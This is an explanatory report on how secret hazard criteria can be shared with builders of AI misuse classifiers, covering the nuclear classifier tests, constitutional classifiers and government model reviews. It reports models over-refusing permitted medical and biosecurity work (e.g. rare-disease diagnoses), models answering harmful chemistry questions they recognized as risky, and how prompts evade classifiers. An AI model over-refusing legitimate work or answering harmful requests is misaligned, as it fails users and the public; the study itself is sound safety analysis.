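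Only four manufacturers had certified systems in 2009, and three of them had made most of the roughly 1,500 scanners installed after the September 11, 2001, attacks. The Department of Homeland Security wanted universities, national laboratories and companies in other industries to work on the problem too, according to ALERT, a research center it funds at Northeastern University. Crawford writes in *Working With Third Parties* of a "Need to involve more smart people".

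A university researcher can't design for a target they aren't allowed to know, so secret requirements were an obvious obstacle, though probably not the only one. Crawford doesn't blame secrecy for the shortage of outsiders, and manufacturers also withheld parts of their own methods.

ALERT gave researchers a different task with the same structure. *ALERT AATR Final Report* (Paglieroni, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2018) describes a project in which the targets were saline, rubber and clay instead of explosives. Developers received about 180 scans that showed where these materials were. They then had to build software that could look for any material, given a short specification of its X-ray properties, mass and thickness. The specification did not name the material but gave the range of X-ray measurements to look for, which is roughly what an official might release about a real explosive.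 Independent testers ran the software on other scans, which could include other materials, and did not tell the developers where the targets were.

ALERT (2018) published one team's results, which show how much the difficulty of detection depends on the target. At its most sensitive settings, the team's software found 94% of the clay with a 3% false alarm rate, and 90% of the saline with a 19% false alarm rate. When the team reduced the false alarm rate to about 10%, the software found only 83% of the saline. According to Paglieroni and colleagues, saline and rubber overlap heavily in X-ray measurements, while saline and clay overlap less. A rough description may be enough for a target that stands out, but even a precise one may not be enough for a target that resembles its surroundings if the scanner can't measure the difference.

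Another developer in the project, whose slides ALERT also published, had the same trouble as a builder with a sanitized list. The specification gave a density range and a minimum mass and thickness, but no examples of the threat. The developer could estimate false alarms from ordinary scans but had no data for estimating detection, and wrote that it was "hard to predict performance". Similarly, builders of misuse classifiers who have plenty of harmless conversations and no harmful ones can estimate how many legitimate users, such as students, they will wrongly flag, but not how many weapons designers they will stop.

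The Lawrence Livermore team, which wrote the final report, worked directly from the specification and did not train its software on the scans, because they might not represent what the next specification would require. For real threats, the laboratory's *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications* describes a detector whose only information about threats comes from statistical summaries of the target materials. The laboratory says this lets the detector adapt quickly when threats change. A summary can therefore be enough to build a working detector, and is easier to update than a large collection of examples. But a statistical summary of a real explosive may be just as sensitive as the requirement it replaces.

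Speed was the main reason for the project. Under the existing process, a change in requirements meant recertifying the scanner and sometimes redesigning it. ALERT set a goal of putting new detection software into use on the same day that officials identify a new threat, which would be impossible if outside developers had to wait for a sanitized specification each time. The plan was to sanitize the task once, let outsiders build software that accepts any specification, and have cleared officials enter the secret values.

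Perhaps the most useful lesson for AI safeguards is that a company could build a misuse classifier that reads its criteria from a separate file, and test it on harmless criteria such as the bread recipe. Cleared staff would then supply the secret criteria. The builders would know that the classifier works in general but not how well it works on the hazard, and the finished classifier would have to run somewhere approved to hold the secret.

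The substitute task did bring people in. More than 15 research groups across the United States have worked on algorithms for luggage scanners, according to ALERT, which counts this as one of its achievements. This shows that outsiders will take part if they have something to work on, but it is little evidence of whether airports became better at finding explosives. The Transportation Security Administration also collects scans of real explosives at Tyndall, an Air Force base in Florida, and shares them with outside algorithm developers. Using real explosives avoids the weaknesses of saline and clay, but the agency has to decide whom to trust with the scans.

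### Secret signatures for defense contractors

In 2011 the Pentagon tried sharing secrets without sanitizing them. The NSA had collected signatures, which are patterns that identify malicious code, and some of them were secret. The Pentagon gave these to the internet carriers of 17 defense companies, including Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. The carriers used them to filter the companies' incoming email and redirect traffic headed for malicious sites, so the companies were protected without having to handle the signatures themselves.

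Miles reports in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses* that, about halfway through the 90-day trial, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had already revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions.

A later evaluation, which the Defense Department commissioned from Carnegie Mellon University, was less favorable. The department shared it with Congress but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from *The Washington Post*. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the *Post*'s story, only two of the 52 cases of malicious activity in the pilot were detected using NSA data that the companies did not already have. Benton's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* adds that the signatures were "stale when deployed" in the early stages, and that in many cases they did not stop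 anything the companies couldn't have blocked themselves. Companies with less mature defenses benefited more.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lynn counted signatures and attempts, while the evaluators asked how much each detection depended on the secret data. Many new signatures can produce very few new detections if most match attacks that never come or that the companies already block. It is still unclear how "hundreds" of stopped intrusions became 52 cases, though one case may cover many attempts. The evaluators' question is more useful for deciding whether a secret is worth sharing.

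The count is also limited because it treats every detection as equal, when an intelligence agency is most likely to know something unique about a skilled and patient attacker. If one of the two cases was a foreign service inside a missile program, that detection alone might have justified the pilot. The signatures might also have performed better if they had arrived sooner, so the result partly reflects the delay.

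The pilot's successor had similar trouble. The Department of Homeland Security took it over in 2013 with orders to extend it to all 16 sectors of critical infrastructure. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that, a year later, the program reached three of them through only two service providers. Another 22 organizations had signed agreements to receive the data, but most lacked the required security, and vetting could take eight months. One provider complained that most of the data it received was unclassified and available elsewhere, and that some was redundant. The analysts who sent out the data had no way to check whether an item was accurate or new.

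Clearing the recipients kept the details intact but excluded most potential recipients. If that provider was right, most of the material did not require a cleared recipient. Officials could have released the unclassified part widely and vetted recipients only for the rest, but someone would have had to separate the two.

### Testing a neighbor of the secret

Researchers outside government have also had to measure dangerous knowledge without spreading it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost over $200,000 to develop. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or is a component of the most dangerous knowledge, but they don't ask for the most dangerous knowledge itself. This approach assumes that a model without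 the related knowledge also lacks the dangerous kind.

The team used its own form of sanitizing, although no government secrets were involved. Subject experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question. Lawyers reviewed the collection against the export control rules before publication.

This process removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept private and used to check the proxy. Two models each scored about the same on the public and private questions. The team then applied unlearning, which retrains a model to lose its knowledge of a subject. Scores fell by similar amounts on both sets, even though the unlearning method used neither. Li and colleagues conclude that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the private ones.

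This is the best direct evidence that sanitized material can substitute for the original, but it covers only two models from 2024 and one subject. The same experts wrote both sets of questions, so both may have the same blind spots. Multiple-choice scores also measure a model's knowledge, and a proxy that works for that might work much less well for a misuse classifier, which has to identify what a user wants.

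The unlearning results also show that a rough description of what to remove can lead to the loss of useful knowledge. Li and colleagues specified what to remove with keywords such as "bioterrorism" and "penetration testing", together with a collection of related papers and code. On the smaller of the two models, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the overall score did not reveal.

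WMDP is now of little use for measuring the strongest models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions and between 65% and 77% on chemistry. When every model does well, a test can't show which one is more dangerous. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in such benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that they think matter more for real-world risk. A proxy therefore has to become harder as models improve, and experts are more likely to want to keep harder questions private.

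### DualChem

The newest example comes from the US government's AI testing center, CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On October 28, 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its February 2025 research agreement with the center. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on laboratory chemistry that either a legitimate researcher or someone with harmful aims might ask. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them.

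Government experts helped decide the benchmark's scope and question categories. The government also chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Officials can give this kind of help without revealing secret criteria. Builders learn which areas to examine, and uncleared specialists then write the details from their own knowledge.

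Scale has published a paper, the test's general subject areas and the scores of more than 30 models, but not the test data. Max Fenkell, who runs the company's government relations, told FedScoop that Scale withholds the data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do well on familiar questions without being equally good at new ones. Outside safeguard builders are in much the same position as if the questions were secret, because they can't train a misuse classifier on examples they can't see. Scale could give selected builders the data through some form of managed access, in which vetted users get hazardous material that others don't.

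On average, the models answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% alone and about 48% with help from an AI model. Because the test measures answers to questions rather than laboratory work, the practical danger could be larger or smaller than the gap suggests.

The models were worse at judging risk than at chemistry. They often recognized that a question could be used for harm and then answered it anyway. When Scale asked them to rate how serious each case was, their ratings matched the experts' only weakly, even though they had seen examples that experts had labelled benign or harmful. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that the team had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this pattern.

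These models therefore already recognize which topics are sensitive, and a sanitized list of alarming subjects would add little. They need a better sense of which questions within a sensitive subject are serious, and officials tend to remove that information when they sanitize a list. In this case, however, uncleared chemists could supply the ratings. Scale sells evaluations and has offered to build more for the government, so it has an interest in finding a gap that such work could fill. Even so, DualChem suggests that a company should ask how much expert judgment it can get from ordinary specialists before it asks officials for secrets.

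### How much the secret detail is worth

The cyber pilot and WMDP both suggest that secret or sensitive detail often adds little. The pilot's result probably applies to other cyber defenses, because companies see attacks on their own networks every day and can share what they learn. It applies poorly to nuclear weapons, because no private company has a collection of real attempts to design a bomb, and uncleared physicists can't check their guesses against the secret designs. Biology and chemistry are probably in between, since most of the experts work in the open and can write good questions without help from officials.

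Detail is also useful only if it shows up in the conversation. If the bread recipe's secret were the exact temperature of the refrigerator, and bakers never mentioned temperature in their messages, telling the contractor would improve nothing and put the recipe at risk. An official can ask the company whether users mention such a detail, and need not say why. By contrast, a threshold that separates two kinds of question people ask constantly could help a good deal, as the difference between 5 and 200 false positives shows.

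Cleared staff could collect some of the evidence on which hazards are like the temperature and which are like the threshold. They could run a full rule and a sanitized one on the same messages and count the differences, much as the 2011 pilot's evaluators did. If the two rules flag nearly the same messages, there is no good reason to put more people through a clearance. If they don't, the company at least knows that its safeguard is cruder than it looks.

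Officials who want to improve a crude rule can reveal secrets even if they release only examples of harmless messages, which seem safer than examples of harmful ones. For example, the bakery could tell its contractor that a rye starter with a 22-hour rest is fine if it contains no malt. This would spare many innocent customers a refusal, but it would also tell the contractor that malt matters, and a few more examples like it would give away the whole recipe.

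## Building and testing a misuse classifier: the nuclear case

Anthropic and the NNSA announced their nuclear misuse classifier in August 2025. The published test results look excellent but don't show whether the tool is precise enough for everyday use.

### Red teaming in a Top Secret cloud

NNSA experts began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top secret environment. It relied on its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use.

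Bringing the model to the experts meant that if Claude wrote something classified, it was already on a system approved to hold it, and the person reading it had a clearance. Companies that test alone lack these protections. The drawback was that Anthropic's engineers could learn only what the NNSA chose to tell them.

The NNSA seems to have told Anthropic very little. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic says that the NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" and that the company doesn't publish the results. (It also dates the formal partnership to February 2024, two months before the testing that Axios describes.) An engineer might hear that a new model did worse than the last one without seeing any of the answers that caused concern.

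### From warning signs to a working tool

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic its list of warning signs, meant to separate conversations about developing weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to see it. Anthropic has not published the list, and publishing it would help people avoid detection.

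Two of Anthropic's teams turned the list into a misuse classifier. To test it, they needed conversations with known labels, but they couldn't use secret examples or users' chats. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate more artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300.

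Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether each score matched the correct label. The company then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

This method reveals few secrets, because an expert can tell the company that a label is wrong without explaining why. But each correction still reveals some information, and corrections that are harmless individually could reveal a secret when combined, so officials have to consider them together as well as one at a time.

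Repeating the process can also make the test results look too good. When builders adjust a classifier after seeing its mistakes, it improves most on the prompts they used. They normally set some prompts aside for a final test, but Anthropic has not said whether it did so. If its published figures come from prompts that had already guided the adjustments, the classifier would probably do worse on new ones.

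### What the test figures show

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures are easy to confuse. Axios first reported that the classifier had wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless conversations, and later corrected the story to say that it had missed 5.2% of harmful ones.

Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but a reader can calculate the split from the error rates. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, and the errors made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. Harmful prompts were therefore about 73% of the test (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a test of 300 prompts, that means about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about a dozen, and about 80 harmless ones.

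The overall figure of 96.2% is therefore of little use outside the test. Flagging every prompt would have scored 73%. In real traffic, almost every conversation is harmless, so a tool that never flagged anything would be right well over 99% of the time despite missing all misuse.

Eighty harmless prompts are also too few to show that false positives are rare. If the true false positive rate were 3.7%, all 80 would still pass about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out rates up to about 3.7% by the usual statistical standard. The detection rate is less uncertain because the test used about 220 harmful prompts. The true detection rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 91% and 97%.

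The difference between false positive rates of zero and 3.7% matters a great deal when misuse is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, an invented figure because nobody has published the real one. Ten million conversations would then include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier would catch about 95. The last column of the table shows how many harmless prompts a test would need, with none flagged, to support each rate with the same confidence.

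| True false positive rate | False flags in 10 million conversations | Share of flags that are correct | Harmless test prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 0.03% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% | 300,000 |

Even at a rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the flags would be false.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear technology and are easy for a classifier to recognize as harmless. The harmless test prompts seem to have been harder cases about nuclear subjects. If 1 conversation in 1,000 touches on such a subject, and the classifier makes mistakes only on those, a false positive rate of 3.7% among them would produce about 370 false flags in ten million conversations. About a fifth of all flags would then be correct, and human reviewers could handle the total.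 The published figures are consistent with both this outcome and one in which reviewers get too many false alarms to handle.

The missed prompts are also hard to interpret because misses are unlikely to be random. A way of asking that gets past the classifier once will probably do so again. Designing a weapon would take many conversations, and the chance that three harmful ones in a row would escape is probably higher than the roughly 1 in 7,000 expected if misses were random. A test based on the NNSA's own examples also may not include the wording that a real weapons designer would use.

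### What happened in real use

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already using it experimentally to monitor some of Claude's traffic. Anthropic found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the artificial ones, but thought the classifier still worked well.

When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. The tests had produced no false positives, evidently because they included too few conversations of this kind. The false positive rate can also change from week to week even if the classifier stays the same, because a crisis can lead many more people to ask about nuclear weapons.

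Anthropic cleared these conversations with a second tool, which it calls hierarchical summarization. This tool reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that they were harmless. This second step allows the classifier to flag conversations fairly broadly. The tool needed no nuclear secrets to recognize a discussion of current events, so better use of context can fix some false positives without more help from the government. Context may not help much with a technical question that only a weapons scientist could judge. Reviewing conversations in groups also suits monitoring better than blocking, since a tool that blocks an answer has to decide before the user reads it.

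The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test in one respect, because the builders had not chosen the prompts. But the testers used deliberately concerning prompts, which are probably easier to spot than those of someone trying to look like a student. Anthropic did not say how many prompts the testers tried or how many the classifier missed. It also has not reported catching a real weapons designer, though there may not have been any.

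### Knowledge or material

Some experts doubt that nuclear knowledge is the most important thing to guard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, held workshops with nuclear security specialists in 2025. Its *Research Update* (2026) concludes that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that it may be better to focus on protecting facilities and material than on what AI models can do. The specialists thought the worst outcomes were theft of material usable in a weapon and sabotage that releases radiation.

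If they are right, a classifier that looks for weapon design could miss the more useful kind of help. A model might help a thief by combining public details about a building, its staff and its suppliers. None of those details need involve nuclear physics, and the request might look like an ordinary question about a building or a company. The forum notes that it can be hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is specialized and harmful by itself, and that this is easier in biology and chemistry.

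The forum's conclusion partly reflects the scope of its workshops, which covered civilian nuclear security and deliberately left out weapons development because experts said it was hard to make progress on that without highly classified information. A government that already has nuclear material, or can make it, faces different obstacles, and design knowledge might be much more useful to it. The forum lists classifiers among the safeguards that developers could use. But because nuclear material is hard to get, a nuclear classifier probably prevents less harm than the seriousness of the subject suggests.

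Developers would also run into secrecy if they focused on the security of nuclear facilities instead. The forum suggests they wouldn't, but it also says that much of the important information about security procedures, weaknesses and threats is sensitive or classified, which it calls a "significant barrier" for AI developers. Engineers who want to know which details about a nuclear site are dangerous to combine would again have to ask people who aren't allowed to tell them.

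### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders cannot see the warning signs, the prompts or the NNSA's corrections, so they cannot tell whether the test was difficult. The NNSA confirmed that the labels were correct, which is the most valuable check anyone made. But if its experts left a dangerous subject off the list of warning signs because it was too secret to mention, they may also have left it out of the example prompts they supplied. The classifier could then get an excellent score while failing to detect any misuse involving that subject.

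Not all of this is due to secrecy. Anthropic could publish the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier flags without revealing how to build a weapon. Since nearly all conversations are harmless, that number would be close to the false positive rate, which the small test could not measure. The company could also report how many flags remain after the second step. The Atomic Energy Act is unlikely to prevent either disclosure, though Anthropic may have commercial reasons to withhold the figures or may worry that attackers would learn something from them.

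Anthropic uses the classifier only to monitor, which makes it harder to study from outside. Researchers can test a safeguard that blocks answers by asking a thousand questions and counting the refusals, but a classifier that only monitors gives them no sign that it has flagged anything. Researchers who asked realistic weapons questions would also risk getting answers that the law treats as secret.

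### Classifiers built from open rules

Anthropic has built other misuse classifiers, mainly for biology and chemistry, without any known help from secret criteria. Developers start with written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that describe what content the classifier should block or allow. They use these rules to produce labelled examples and train the classifier on them. The nuclear project similarly went from a written description to artificial prompts. The main difference is that specialists without clearance can write and criticize the rules for biology.

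The early results on ordinary users were good. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a first version on 5,000 real conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, where it increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That version also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a version that refused 0.05% of production traffic and added only 3.5% to the computing needed. The second of its two stages is a small Claude model that the developers trained further for the task.

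These classifiers also held up well against deliberate attacks. Red teamers found about one serious weakness in the 2026 version per 200,000 attempts. They did not find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets useful answers to a range of forbidden questions. No technique produced answers to all eight test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is still high compared with how rare misuse may be. At the hypothetical rate of 1 harmful conversation in 100,000, at least 98% of those refusals would be mistakes. But because the figure comes from real traffic, a company can use it to estimate how many users it will annoy much better than it could with 80 artificial prompts. The nuclear classifier may be more precise than this one, but outsiders can't tell because no one has published a comparison of the two methods on the same hazard.

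### The cost to scientists

Averages over all traffic can hide serious problems for one profession. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company expected many false positives, but the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

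Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) soon measured the effect in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, giving Fable 5 and three other models eight sets of medical and biological questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of a set based on the US medical licensing exam, 20% of questions about published biomedical research, and 41.5% of a set about images of diseased tissue. The other models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in the written sets. When Fable 5 did answer, it was at least as accurate as any of them.

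Fable 5 missed questions on the licensing exam mostly by refusing to answer them. All three other models correctly answered 83% of the questions it missed, so it was not simply avoiding difficult ones. It mainly refused questions about basic science, such as how a drug acts on the body, and less often questions about patient care decisions. Medical students need this basic science, but it can also help with weapons, so the pattern makes some sense for a biology filter.

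The worst result was on rare diseases. The researchers gave Fable 5 lists of symptoms and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, and it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. When they reworded the requests more neutrally, it still refused 1,011 of those. Many of the refused cases involved severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, which is treatable if found early. Fable 5 refused less often when the cases involved autoimmune diseases in adults. The researchers tested several explanations, including the length of the symptom list and whether it mentioned early death, but only the type of disease explained the pattern well.

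Anthropic says that when the biology classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, so the user should still get an answer. Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5 through the developer interface and found no sign of this. All 1,945 refusals named Fable 5 as the responding model. A hospital's software could therefore have received no answer. However, the tests used exam questions and standard cases, so they don't measure how often real doctors were refused.

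On August 7 Anthropic released a better classifier. It had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. If refusals on the licensing exam fell by the same proportion, they would drop from 17.4% to about 2.6%, though the reduction may be different for exam questions. The company also checked that the classifier still generally reacts to dangerous content, but did not publish a detection rate, so the changes that reduced the number of redirected requests may also have made the classifier miss more misuse.

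This repair would have been harder for a nuclear safeguard. In the biology case, outside researchers could see the refusals, outside biologists could tell Anthropic which ones were unnecessary, and the company could change its rules without asking a government to review the new wording. But open expertise did not prevent the unnecessary refusals. Anthropic chose a very broad rule because it was in a hurry and feared a catastrophe, and a company with access to secrets could make the same choice.

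Professional biologists gained less from the update than students and doctors. Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Such work often involves dangerous substances for good reasons. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

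Anthropic's answer is managed access, which lets vetted life scientists use models with looser biology safeguards. This helps researchers at established institutions more than students or small start-ups with no track record, because established researchers can easily show what they do. It also bases part of the decision on who is asking rather than on the wording of the question, much like a security clearance granted by a company.

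Refusals can also hinder defensive work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether Claude models could screen biological sequences for toxins, a safety task. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't refuse any sequences.

A refusal doesn't show that a model examined the sequence and recognized a toxin, but counting every refusal as a warning would make Opus 4.8 look like quite a good detector. In the *BioFirewall* test, the share of toxins that a model appeared to catch changed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers counted refusals as warnings or left them out. People building a screening tool need an assessment, so they have to find another model if one refuses.

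### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data is attractive for open-weight models because users can switch off a separate misuse classifier but cannot easily add back the knowledge that was filtered out. The Frontier Model Forum points to work by the UK's AI Security Institute on using filtering to make open-weight models harder to tamper with. The Forum considers filtering promising but says its effectiveness is still an open research question.

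A filter built from public criteria can be broad, since nobody has to decide whether a particular user means harm. But its mistakes last longer than a classifier's. Anthropic improved its biology classifier within two months by retraining a small system, whereas a developer that had filtered out too much biology might have to retrain its main model. That developer would also need to train a second model to give vetted scientists access to more knowledge, while Anthropic can do so by loosening its safeguards. The WMDP unlearning experiment damaged a model's knowledge of introductory virology, which suggests that there is a real danger of filtering out useful knowledge too.

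A developer could leave documents that are obviously about nuclear weapon design out of its training data without consulting the government. It would have more trouble with documents that are dangerous only in combination, because only someone who knows the secret can tell which ones matter. Filtering is also less effective for a model that can search the web, since the model may find the missing documents there. The forum therefore also suggests that nuclear organizations reduce the sensitive information they make public, which would help whether or not a developer filters its data. The obvious drawback is that people who live near a reactor would learn less about it.

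### Whether other companies followed

Anthropic hoped that other developers would copy the nuclear project. It planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. More than a year later, no other company appears to have announced using the tool or building its own version with the NNSA. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page lists no other adopter. The forum publishes material on nuclear threats only after experts have reviewed it, so a company could have adopted the approach quietly.

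A company might also have practical reasons not to build a classifier this way. Anthropic offered its method as a blueprint for working with the NNSA, so a developer would still need the agency's time. The NNSA's capacity for such projects is not public, but its weapons scientists have other work. A small developer would also have to find staff to write prompts, process corrections and review flags for misuse that its users may never attempt. And after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in 2026, other companies had reason to wonder how long such a partnership would last.

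Recent system cards contain little about nuclear risk. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it relied on the NNSA for nuclear and radiological tests and ran none itself. At the time, its formal danger thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports on thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only, and has no section on tests for nuclear risk. The NNSA may have stopped testing, or Anthropic may have stopped mentioning it. Either way, there is even less public information than in February about whether the newest Claude models can help with a nuclear weapon.

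OpenAI also says little on the subject. The introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models' cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. OpenAI did test its older o1 model for nuclear risk, recruiting nine radiological and nuclear experts with experience in industry and government to question a version it had not trained to refuse. The newer card's omission doesn't prove that OpenAI has stopped such testing, particularly since the results may be too sensitive to publish.

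*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tests how far a model helps people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It gives high priority to investigating why the model provided help with radiological weapons, and medium priority to investigating why the model helped users reach expert-level nuclear plans in one test. Those users would still need nuclear material, but the results give developers reason to keep testing for nuclear risk and to say publicly whether they do.

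## Testing models against secret thresholds

Government testers could tell the public some of what companies leave out of their system cards. They can examine a model before its release, and some of them may read secrets that the company's staff cannot. The US government's testers published some of their findings until June 2026. Officials now use a secret benchmark to decide which models they want to review.

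### From a taskforce to five agreements

In an October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden told agencies across the government to work together on the technology's safety. A month later the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health.

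The taskforce's members planned to develop tests together and red team models for nuclear, biological, chemical, cyber and other risks. The institute dealt with AI companies, while the laboratories and the NSA had cleared specialists who could recognize a dangerous answer. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI, which kept the taskforce going. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies.

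CAISI gets models through voluntary agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. ExecutiveGov reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers see what information a model can provide when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, as in the NNSA's tests of Claude.

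This system was never very open. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some developers of the most advanced models. But CAISI could publish when it chose to. Its reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, described significant security weaknesses that companies could consider before using the models.

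### What the June order asks of a developer

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a new review process with help from other officials.

Suppose a developer expects the model it is training to be very good at finding flaws in software. Under the order, agencies develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure such abilities. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can ask during development whether its model qualifies, but cannot work out the answer in advance.

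The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify under the order. Nuclear, chemical and biological tests can continue under TRAINS and the CAISI agreements, but the order adds nothing to them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and judge models by it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes outside assessors. Early mistakes seem likely because the agencies had two months to design a test for abilities that change with every release.

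If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order counts these days back from the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe them as the last 30 days before public release, but public release may come later.

R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A full 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of the current gap, but would have taken less than a fifth of the gap in 2023. An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Gizmodo, so a developer might have had its next model ready before officials finished reviewing the last one.

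It is also unclear what happens when the period ends. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) notes that outsiders don't know when the period starts or what would justify extending it. De Mooy proposes that the developer be free to release the model when the period ends unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it.

The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. Early access lets a power company, for example, fix its weak points before attackers get the same tool, so whoever picks the partners decides which defenders get a head start. Under the order, the choice is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organizations had access under the summer's informal arrangements, also without published criteria. Researchers, small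 firms and civil society groups have no obvious way to get on such a list.

### How voluntary it is

This section of the order ends by stating that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security argues that the administration had no choice, because it could not lawfully create a licensing system without a statute, and the order does not invoke one.

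Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The government approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the models the next day.

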